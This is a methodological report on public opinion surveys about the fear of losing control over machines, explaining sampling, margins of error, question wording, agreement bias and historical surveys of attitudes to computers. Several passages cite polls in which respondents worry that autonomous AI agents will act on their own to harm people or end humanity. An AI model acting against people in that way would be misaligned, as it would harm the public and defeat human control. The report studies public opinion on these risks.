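# Public opinion surveys on the fear of losing control over machines: what they measure, how stable it is and what it predicts

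## What surveys mean by losing control, and how to read their numbers

Pollsters have asked the public about computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, and many of their questions touch on the fear of losing control over machines. Most of these surveys come from the United States and Europe. A polling organisation asks about a thousand people a fixed question, selects or weights them to resemble a country's adults, and publishes the share who chose each answer. In this report, *control fear* means worry, expressed in a survey answer, that machines will act beyond human direction or that people will lose their say over them.

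Some American survey results from 2026 seem hard to reconcile, but they come from quite different questions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The polling firm YouGov (2026) found that 45% were concerned that AI will end the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 33% were more worried about autonomous AI than about people who use AI to do harm. Differences in dates and samples may also account for some of the spread.

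### Five things that polls run together

The most everyday fear of losing control is about a person's own say over a machine, and the standard example is the self-driving car. Pew Research Center's 2017 survey *Automation in Everyday Life* asked people whether they would ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the chance, and many who declined said they did not want to hand control to a machine. Pew, a nonpartisan American research organisation, has since asked about personal control directly. In its *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, and 61% wanted more control. Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?* describes a Pew question about brain implants that sharpen thinking. If the wearer could switch the effect on and off, 32% would find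 the implants more acceptable and 16% less acceptable.

People may also worry about living under automated decisions, such as a loan refusal from a system they never touch. A typical survey question is whether AI should make the final decision on who gets parole. Fewer than one in ten Americans would allow that without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and the figure is as low for hiring, loans, college admission and priority for a medical procedure. Many of the same people would accept a lesser role for AI, and 34% would let it assist in hiring. People object to the lack of a human judge in these cases, even though the system may be doing exactly what the bank or the parole board wants.

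Machines that act on their own against people are a different matter, because the harm can happen without anyone wanting it. Quinnipiac asked, roughly, whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision.) People using AI came first, by 52% to 33%. Respondents who feared both had to pick one, so the 33% is not the share who fear autonomous machines.

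The other side of that choice is *misuse worry*, the concern that people will use AI to harm others. When YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI resulting in "the creation of harmful weapons", 44% were very concerned and another 28% somewhat concerned. Misuse worry differs from control fear because the machine obeys and the danger comes from the person giving the orders. A machine that always did what its user wanted would therefore relieve control fear but not misuse worry.

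*Extinction worry* is concern that AI could end or threaten human survival, and it is the most extreme form of control fear that pollsters ask about. When YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 18% said very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% said they could. Much of the gap is probably due to phrasing. Neither question specifies how this would happen, so someone who imagines a war fought with AI-designed weapons can give the same answer as someone who imagines machines turning on their makers. Even these figures may therefore include some worry about misuse.

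The Associated Press poll's item about keeping AI "under human control" is even less specific. Respondents could agree with any of these dangers in mind, or none in particular, because the item is about what the government should do rather than what they fear. It is therefore a reasonable measure of support for a principle but a poor measure of fear.

Control fear differs from *general concern*, an overall judgement that AI or robots are more worrying than welcome. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, but they may be thinking of fake videos or the loss of privacy. A rise in general concern is therefore weak evidence of a rise in control fear.

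Fear of losing a job also needs its own measure, separate from fear of losing control. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate, loading and unloading. The haulage firm in that picture still controls its trucks, and the driver loses his living because they work. Job worry also depends on having a job to lose. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but another 30% were not working at all. Excluding those not working raises the figure to about 41%. YouGov put a similar question only to employed people and found 36% concerned. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 70% expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but that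 is a forecast about the economy, which a retired person with nothing at stake can share.

### Who answers

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center recruits its regular respondents by drawing residential addresses at random, which it says gives nearly all American adults a chance to be chosen. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of volunteers, many of whom join through advertisements or reward sites. The pollster draws respondents from the pool and weights them, counting some answers more heavily than others, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits. YouGov works this way, and the Rutgers survey also used a nonprobability sample.

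Modern probability panels don't quite meet the textbook definition, because the pollster knows the chance of choosing each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join. They are still considerably more accurate than opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each kind with official figures on 28 measures, including voting, health and work. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. The probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who join panels are unusually civic-minded.

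No official count exists of the people who fear losing control of machines, so nobody can check survey estimates of that fear in the same way. We have to assume that if a panel's estimate for food stamps is wrong, its estimates of attitudes to AI may be wrong by a similar amount, in an unknown direction. Still, national totals from opt-in panels often come close to the benchmarks. Dutwin (2025), in *It's Time to Be Honest*, sees a greater danger in subgroups, where the estimates become less stable, and singles out Hispanic respondents and adults under 30.

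Fraud has made opt-in online surveys even less reliable. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) reports that YouGov apologised for surveys from 2024 that seemed to show young Britons returning to church. Staff had failed to switch on several quality controls, and fraudulent respondents were concentrated in the groups of interest. Langer also cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels and in 41% of cases in one. He does not distinguish polls about AI from other polls here, but there is no obvious reason they would be exempt.

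### How large a difference has to be

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population, by luck. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call the resulting margin of error "wiggle room". For a single percentage the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence: in about 95 random samples out of 100, the result will fall within this distance of the true value. Because n sits under a square root, precision is expensive, and halving the margin takes four times as many people.

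Comparing two separate polls requires a wider margin, since luck can push each of them:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In an invented example, two polls a year apart each ask 1,100 people whether they fear losing control of AI, and the share who say yes rises from 37% to 43%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 4.1. The 6-point rise exceeds that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the second poll had found 40%, the 3-point rise would have been consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7, so the two polls alone could not show whether opinion had changed. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking at a run of polls instead, since several small changes in the same direction can be good evidence of a trend even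 when no single change is.

These formulas assume a simple random sample with no weighting. Weighting corrects some errors but makes the results more variable, and statisticians call the increase the *design effect*. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026 it was 1.67. Multiplying the margin by the square root of the design effect, about 1.29, turns a plain margin of 2.7 points into the 3.48 that Annenberg reports. The same correction raises the margin for the invented polls from 4.1 points to 5.3, which the 6-point rise still narrowly exceeds.

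Smaller groups have larger margins of error. With 160 respondents, roughly the number of Hispanic adults in an ordinary American poll, the margin for a single percentage is about 8 points. The smaller group is sometimes easy to miss. YouGov surveyed 1,099 people but showed each of them only 10 of 15 possible harms from AI, so its figure for harmful weapons is based on about 730 people.

The formula covers only error due to chance. Leading questions, dishonest answers and missing groups of respondents add error that the margin doesn't include. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error. It adds that the ordinary margin does not apply to opt-in surveys, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. Pollsters may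 still publish some measure of precision for such samples if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions (AAPOR, 2016).

Many pollsters publish a margin of error even for opt-in panels. YouGov gives ±3.8 points for its April 2026 survey, which is what the standard formula yields after a correction for weighting. That figure is best read as a minimum, because it covers only the chance error expected in a random sample of the public, and an opt-in panel is made up of volunteers.

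### Change in the population and change in people

Measuring change takes a *trend question*, one that pollsters repeat in the same words to comparable samples. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is an example. In April 2023, 19% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, almost the same as three years later. Such series are scarce; Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI provide only a snapshot. A series can be useful even if the sample is imperfect. A panel that overstates fear by 5 points every time will still measure a rise correctly, but an influx of bots would change that error.

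Most long series are *repeated cross-sections*, meaning that each survey questions new people. They show how the population changes but not how individuals do. Suppose 40% of adults express control fear in one year and 40% the next. The same people may have been afraid both times, or half of them may have stopped being afraid while an equal number of others became afraid. The published percentages would be identical, although people's fear would be settled in the first case and less stable in the second.

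Only a *panel study*, which interviews the same people again, can tell these cases apart. Annenberg ran one in 2026, questioning 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in the summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Individual answers changed more, with a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. Presumably some people changed their minds and others answered carelessly, but two interviews are not enough to separate these effects. The question measured general concern, so it is only a rough guide to how firmly people hold fears of losing control.

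Interviewing the same people twice also makes real shifts easier to detect. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among those interviewed twice, it rose by 12.5 points, with a narrower interval from 9.0 to 16.1.

Researchers who compare groups, or who test whether a news story changes opinion, often report average scores on a scale instead of percentages. They describe the gap between two averages with the *standardised difference*, written d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers. If women average 3.4 on a five-point scale of worry and men 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.2. Researchers usually call that small. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will be more worried than a randomly chosen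 man about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. A small d can still lie far outside the margin of error. With 10,000 people in each group, even a d of 0.05 is too large to attribute to chance, though it would hardly matter to policymakers.

How much weight fears of losing control deserve then depends on three questions. How stable are they from year to year, both in the population as a whole and in the same person? How much do they depend on a person's circumstances and outlook, on the news and on the pollster's wording? And what do they predict about the rules people support, how they vote and the laws that follow?

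## How the wording of a question changes the fear it finds

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll included two questions about dangerous AI, and the answers seem to conflict. On the threat to human survival, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat). Yet when people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and only 33% about autonomous AI agents. The same poll could therefore be used to argue either that Americans are afraid of AI itself or that they are mostly afraid of how other people will use it.

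### Rating one danger or choosing between two

Both figures can be right, because the Quinnipiac University Poll let people rate the threat to survival on its own but allowed only one answer to the choice question. Someone whose worry is nine out of ten about misuse and eight about autonomous agents would be counted among the 52% who chose misuse, and the result would not show their worry about autonomous agents.

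In the published totals, 73% of adults were concerned about survival and 52% chose human misuse. These shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of adults must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since the survival question also covers disasters that humans cause with AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about AI in human hands. The choice question cannot support the word "much", because it measures only how many people chose each answer, not how much more one option worried them than the other.

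A rating question about autonomous machines gives a very different impression from the 33%. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Ratings are better for measuring how many people have a fear, and forced choices for finding which fear comes first. Forced choices are also harder to answer. About 2% gave no opinion on the survival question, compared with 12% on the forced choice, where another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm from either. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, counts suggesting an either-or trade-off that leaves out other considerations as a framing effect.

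### What "concerned" means

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, objected that respondents could be reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Nearly everyone would regard the end of the human race as terrible, so a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can say "very concerned" without exaggerating.

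Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. On 21 April 2023, it surveyed 2,444 US adults from Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and statistically adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated far less worry about extinction than YouGov did in the same month.

| Answer about AI and human extinction, April 2023 | Share of US adults | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
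| At least somewhat concerned that AI will cause it | 46% | YouGov |
| AI at least somewhat likely to cause it, no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause it within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause it within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single most likely cause | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

The time limits probably account for much of the fall from 44% to 22% and then 9%, since YouGov's respondents could think about the very distant future. The answer options matter too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which people who saw a small chance could choose.

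Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more, which is low for a question that covers everything from lost jobs to extinction. But Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for other issues, and people may not spend much of their day worrying about nuclear war either. Daily worry was also more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction, so it is closer to a measure of general concern than of fear of losing control.

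YouGov's own data support the objection to "concerned". In a second poll that April, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably many believers expect such an end but don't fear it or think it should be prevented. The two figures for AI are nearly equal, but this could be a coincidence. Some people may be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, while others may expect it and be resigned to it.

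People might also hide their real view for fear of seeming unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that respondents may have overestimated other people's fears. Even if 18% were the true figure, it would be far below the 44% that YouGov found with a question that set no time limit.

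Results from more recent polls on likelihood differ just as widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, in a poll that ended in early June, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned with a public warning just before the September poll, so some of the difference may be a real rise in fear. But "a moderate chance" is also a much lower threshold than "likely", and a person who puts the risk at 20% could consider it moderate but not likely.

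### Ranking dangers and naming them

YouGov's second poll in April 2023 put AI in a list of nine possible causes of human extinction. Of those polled, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. AI ranked above an act of God, an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). For perceived likelihood, AI ranked seventh, ahead of only infertility and an alien invasion.

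If a quarter of adults say they are concerned about an alien invasion, some of the concern about the other causes on the list is likely to be just as casual. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes.

When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the one most likely cause from a short list, few chose the middling fears. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, the lowest share of any specific threat on the list. More than half of YouGov's respondents were concerned about a pandemic, so a low share here means that people fear something else more, or at least think it likelier, not that few people fear the threat. The survey also dates from the spring of 2023, and AI may no longer come last.

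Prompted questions name a danger that people may never have thought about. Open questions let people answer in their own words, which shows what comes to mind without prompting. In a 2023 review of opinion surveys, the research group AI Impacts concluded that the most salient dangers of AI to the public were misinformation and deepfakes, automation, and the loss of privacy and security. Losing control of AI was less salient.

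Sorting open answers into categories takes judgement. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports the reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe, with one category for "Lack of Control and Regulation" and another for AI becoming autonomous, as in the *Terminator* films. An answer like "nobody is controlling it" could go in either. The person might mean that Congress has passed no law or that the machine acts on its own, and only the second is clearly a fear of losing control over machines.

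Rethink Priorities used open questions to study people who were not worried. In June 2023 it polled 2,503 Americans on a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Elsey and Moss, 2023). It found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked those who disagreed to explain why, and the most common reason, which 36% mentioned, was that other problems mattered more. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and only 8.8% said that AI would stay under our control. Disagreement with the statement is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts people to keep control. The 8.8% figure doesn't measure that trust either, since people who write a sentence or two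 leave out much of what they believe.

### Agreement bias

Some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence or *agreement bias*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey methodologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. Experimenters measure it by giving a random half of respondents the opposite of each statement. If people answered purely on content, the share who agree that a claim is true would match the share who disagree that it is false. Political scientists who did this with conspiracy theories found that agreement bias could inflate estimates of belief in some of them by 50% or more, enough to turn a true 20% into 30%.

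Agreement bias may also affect surveys on AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. Agreeing with both is reasonable, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome, but agreement bias would produce the same overlap. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the overlap is due to bias.

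Yes-or-no questions carry the same risk. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave examples such as developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, so it's hard to see how anyone could confidently say no. The question is also mainly about worry over misuse, so the 63% is not evidence of a fear of losing control.

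Agreement bias can also hide fear. In a test described in *How to improve survey data reliability by labeling scales*, the market research company Kantar asked people how experienced and how comfortable they were with AI. Half the sample saw a scale from 1 to 5 labelled only at the ends, and the other half saw one with every point labelled. On the partly labelled scale, answers bunched at the fourth point, which Kantar attributes to agreement bias. On the comfort question, this bias may make people look more at ease than they are.

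### The order of questions and the description of AI

Earlier questions in a survey can affect later answers. Before YouGov first asked about the end of the human race, in early April 2023, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics complained, YouGov moved the alarming material to the end of its second poll, also asked about other causes of extinction, and first gave people a chance to say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was 46% in both polls.

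This is reassuring, but it was not an experiment. YouGov changed several things at once, so one change may have raised concern while another lowered it. The second poll also had only 1,000 respondents, so an effect of up to about 3 points could have gone unnoticed. Another comparison within that poll suggests that mentioning a cause matters. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were that the human race would end, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race should also be concerned that it would end, so many people seem to have needed the example before they felt concerned.

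YouGov tested the effect of wording by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of a question about a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it cited technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 7 points even before weighting, so the experiment could only have ruled out large effects. The version that cited only supporters had drawn 69% support in the first poll. The 8-point drop may be due to the new question order or to the fading of the news about the leaders' open letter.

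The way a pollster describes AI may affect how much fear of losing control a survey finds. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% of respondents expected it to do more harm than good, while 9% expected more good. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question, and 31% expected more harm while 48% expected more good. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine hostile machines with a will of their own. The two polls also differed in their samples and answer options, and nobody has isolated the phrase's effect by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings.

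### "Don't know" and answers made up on the spot

Some polls make it much easier than others to give no opinion. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% expected more good, and only 13% had no opinion. Quinnipiac found a larger negative share among all respondents, but among those who took a side, 78% were negative in the Reuters poll and 61% in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the ranking of two polls can depend on how many people are undecided.

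Pollsters disagree about whether to offer a neutral or "not sure" option. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) left the neutral option out of a question on remote work, citing research by Krosnick and colleagues that people choose such options to avoid thinking. But when there is no such option, people who have no opinion may make one up. Pew Research Center (2025) offered "not sure" when it asked about the future impact of AI, but always placed it last. It also reversed the order of the other answers for some respondents, so that any preference for the top of the list would cancel out. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) includes unsure respondents in the total when it calculates percentages, and leaving them out would raise the percentages for the other answers.

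Many people answer these questions knowing little about AI. In the Rutgers survey of 2026, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about what guessing would produce. Rethink Priorities has warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers people give because they were asked.

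The organisers of a forecasting tournament asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an estimate in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Percentages may nudge people towards whole numbers, and a list of rare events may nudge them towards tiny ones, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to what they believed. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind before they were asked. AI Impacts found a similar problem across surveys, with median estimates of 1% in one and 15% in another. It argued that true attitudes must be well below 15%, because people regard several other risks as bigger.

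Careless reading also affects answers. In an experiment on a different subject, YouGov tested grids in which one introductory line applies to a whole list of items. When the word "ban" was in the introductory line, the answers did not fit respondents' politics, apparently because many had answered the question they expected to see. The answers did fit when YouGov moved "ban" into the items themselves.

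### What fixed wording can rescue

A pollster can still defend a flawed question if its wording never changes, because a constant bias in the wording distorts a trend no more than a constant error in the sample does. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the same words in April 2025 and March 2026 to ask how AI would affect the number of jobs, and the share expecting a decrease rose from 56% to 70%. A constant bias can't explain that rise, or why concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed flat among conservatives, as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports.

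The defence works only if the bias is constant, and fixed wording doesn't guarantee that. The preceding questions and the treatment of people who are unsure must also stay the same. Agreement bias might shrink as people learn more about AI and form firmer views. The meaning of the words can also change. Researchers on the AIMS survey, a long-running American study of attitudes to AI, try to prevent this by leaving out company and product names, so that their questions will still make sense decades from now. As *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) acknowledges, this makes the questions fairly abstract. Respondents have to supply their own picture of AI, and someone who pictured a chatbot in 2023 may picture a team of autonomous agents in 2026. A rise in fear would then be real, but part of it would come from respondents picturing a different kind of AI.

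## Surveys about computers from the 1960s to the 1980s

Some Americans were already uneasy about thinking machines in 1963, when Robert Lee surveyed about 3,000 adults using a series of statements about computers. Most of them had probably never seen one. Lee published the results in 1970 and described two attitudes. The first was that the computer is a useful tool. The second was that it is an autonomous thinking machine, and this view came with awe and a sense of inferiority. The second attitude is close to control fear, though a person can feel inferior to a machine without expecting it to escape human control.

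Lee found the two attitudes to be independent, so how useful people thought computers were did not predict how much awe they felt. Suppose that 80% of people thought computers useful and 30% found them unsettling. If the attitudes were independent, 24% of the population (80% of the 30%) would hold both views. If they were opposites, most of the unsettled people would be among the 20% who saw no use in computers. A pollster who asked only whether computers were good or bad could not identify the people who held both views.

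The two attitudes may appear independent partly because of the method. Researchers usually identify such attitudes by factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, and a common version forces the groups to be uncorrelated. Agreement bias can also hide a conflict between two attitudes. People who dislike computers will tend to agree that computers are frightening and disagree that they are useful, but people who agree with everything will say yes to both. In a sample with both kinds of people, the two tendencies can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

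### What Canadians feared in 1971

The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a Canadian study, records its questions and answers much more fully. The government wanted to know how people felt about computers and whether they would accept computer services in their homes. In June 1971, interviewers questioned 1,030 people at home, using a modified probability sample in which every dwelling had a known chance of selection. They spoke only to heads of household, male or female, so most adults who lived with their parents were excluded. To make up for people who were often out, someone who was home only one evening in four counted four times as much as someone who was always home. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points does not account for this weighting, so it is a little too small.

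| Statement about computers, Canada, June 1971 | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment | 71% | 24% |
| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% |
| They will make people think less | 55% | 38% |
| People are going too far in using them | 43% | 38% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |
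| They can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

The statement about computers taking over personal lives comes closest to the fear of losing control. Only 4% strongly agreed with it, and twice as many people rejected it as accepted it. Far more people worried about jobs and about becoming a number. The latter worry is related to control, because institutions give little say to people they treat as numbers. But it is as much about institutions as machines, and people could have had the same complaint about paper files.

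Among Canadians, 86% also agreed that computers were important in scientific research, and 62% said that computers made them think of individuals as numbers, so at least 48% must have agreed with both. The Social Survey Research Centre concluded that the overwhelming majority of people had conflicting attitudes. They appreciated what computers did for society but feared what computers would do to their own lives.

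A factor analysis of 27 answers produced seven groups. The researchers named the largest "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", and it was separate from the group of answers about the benefits of technology, much as in Lee's results. An answer's loading shows how closely it goes with the group as a whole, with a maximum of 1. The loadings in the largest group were 0.63 for people going too far with computers, 0.62 for unemployment, 0.59 for people thinking less, and 0.56 each for computers taking over personal lives and individuals becoming numbers. The group therefore covers a broad dislike of what computers might do to everyday life, and losing control is only one part of it.

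Unlike Lee, the Canadian researchers found that statements about the powers of computers formed a separate group, which they called "Supermachine". These included the statements that computers can think as humans do, that there is almost no limit to what they can do, and that they make some important decisions better than people. Canadians who were impressed by computers were not, on the whole, the same people who feared them. The result is not very firm because the statement about human-like thinking had a loading of only 0.27 and the seven groups together accounted for just 53% of the variation in answers. Still, it is a reason not to treat belief in intelligent machines as a sign of fear.

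The researchers next looked for the characteristics that best separated fearful people from the rest. The best single predictor was whether people expected personal information to leak from computer files. Those who thought a leak unlikely scored 0.28 standard deviations below the average on the loss-of-control scale, and everyone else scored 0.23 above it. The most fearful group, at 0.70 above average, consisted of people without a paid job (including homemakers, students, pensioners and the unemployed) who expected computers to change children's lives greatly or entirely. This group had only 124 members, and the researchers found it by trying many ways of dividing the respondents, so another sample might well have produced a different group.

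Before the survey, the same researchers held group discussions in Toronto and Montreal, where people expressed the fear of losing control more dramatically. Some people in Montreal feared that "robots" would take over. But the moderator had opened by suggesting that people might feel they were "not in control of decisions which affect our lives", and the Toronto participants had also watched part of a film about the future. The discussions show how people talked about their fears, but they are poor evidence of how common the fears were or whether people would have raised them unprompted.

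### Did the fear fall between 1971 and 1975?

In the same year as the Canadian study, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing organisations, and *Time* magazine surveyed the American public. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), which probably describes this survey, reported that a majority of Americans thought computers were improving life. In the best-known negative result, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed.

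The magazine *Creative Computing* asked the same question four years later, in 1975. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that only 37% of adults agreed and 50% disagreed, which the magazine called "a rather positive shift in attitude".

The 17-point drop is too large to be sampling error alone. *Creative Computing* had answers from 300 adults and 543 young people. Even if AFIPS and *Time* had also questioned only 300 adults, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 8 points. But a computer magazine is unlikely to reach a random sample of Americans, so the drop could be due to who answered.

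An invented example shows how much the make-up of a sample can matter. Suppose that one American in ten was a computer enthusiast, and that 35% of enthusiasts and 56% of everyone else thought computers dehumanising. About 54% of a random sample would agree, compared with about 37% of a sample in which nine out of ten people were enthusiasts. These match the two published figures, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind.

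The magazine's other results suggest that it did reach an unusually favourable group. Among its adult respondents, 87% said that computers would improve education, compared with 58% in the Canadian survey. About 63% expected computers to create as many jobs as they eliminated, whereas 71% of Canadians expected them to cause unemployment. Such large gaps are more simply explained by enthusiasm among the people who filled in the form than by Americans being more optimistic than Canadians or opinion changing in four years, though both are possible. Some of the young respondents also came from schools that taught with computers.

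Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) offered "Neutral or No Opinion" as the middle of five answers. About 12% of adults gave neither a positive nor a negative answer to the question on dehumanising, compared with 6% in 1971. Leaving these people out makes the drop since 1971 only slightly smaller, from 57% to 43% instead of from 54% to 37%, so the middle option is not the main reason for it.

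Leaving out people who took no side changes the results much more for young people. Only 40% of them agreed that computers dehumanise, close to the adult figure, but nearly 30% took no side. Among those who did, 57% agreed, the same share as among American adults in 1971. On this calculation, the opinions of a large group in the magazine's own survey look no more favourable than those of the public four years earlier.

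About 92% of adults in the 1975 survey agreed with another item, that a person could not escape the influence of computers, and the magazine reported virtually the same figure for 1971. This match does not show that the two samples are comparable, because nearly everyone agrees with the statement whatever they think of computers. The item also does not measure fear of losing control. An enthusiast could agree with it, and so could someone whose only reason was that a computer produced their bank statements.

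### Who should have a say

The fear of losing control also includes the worry that people will lose their say over machines, and a Californian survey measured something close to this. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports on interviews with a random sample of 980 adults in July 1972. People rated twelve possible technologies on a scale from −3 for strong opposition to +3 for strong support. Urban railways scored highest, at 1.83, and computer data banks scored lowest, at −0.79, below genetic engineering.

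The question described data banks as stores of information about the public's "characteristics and behavior" that would help officials and business managers make decisions, and nothing in it suggested a computer that acted on its own. People were rejecting a system that worked as its owners intended, which is closer to worry about misuse, or dislike of surveillance, than to fear of autonomous machines.

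La Porte and Metlay also asked who had the most say over the use of six technologies and who ought to have it. People chose among eight answers, including government leaders, business leaders, technical experts, the courts and the public. They ranked the public last in actual influence over all six technologies, but first in the influence it ought to have. They thought government and business leaders had the most say over data banks, and wanted both to have much less. They also wanted the courts to have more say over data banks than over any of the other five technologies, presumably to check the organisations that held the data.

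This is good evidence that people felt shut out of decisions about technology, but the feeling was not specific to computers. The gap between the influence people thought the public had and the influence they thought it should have was about as wide for space travel and the military use of space. People can also easily tell an interviewer that the public should have the most say, since the answer commits them to nothing and flatters them.

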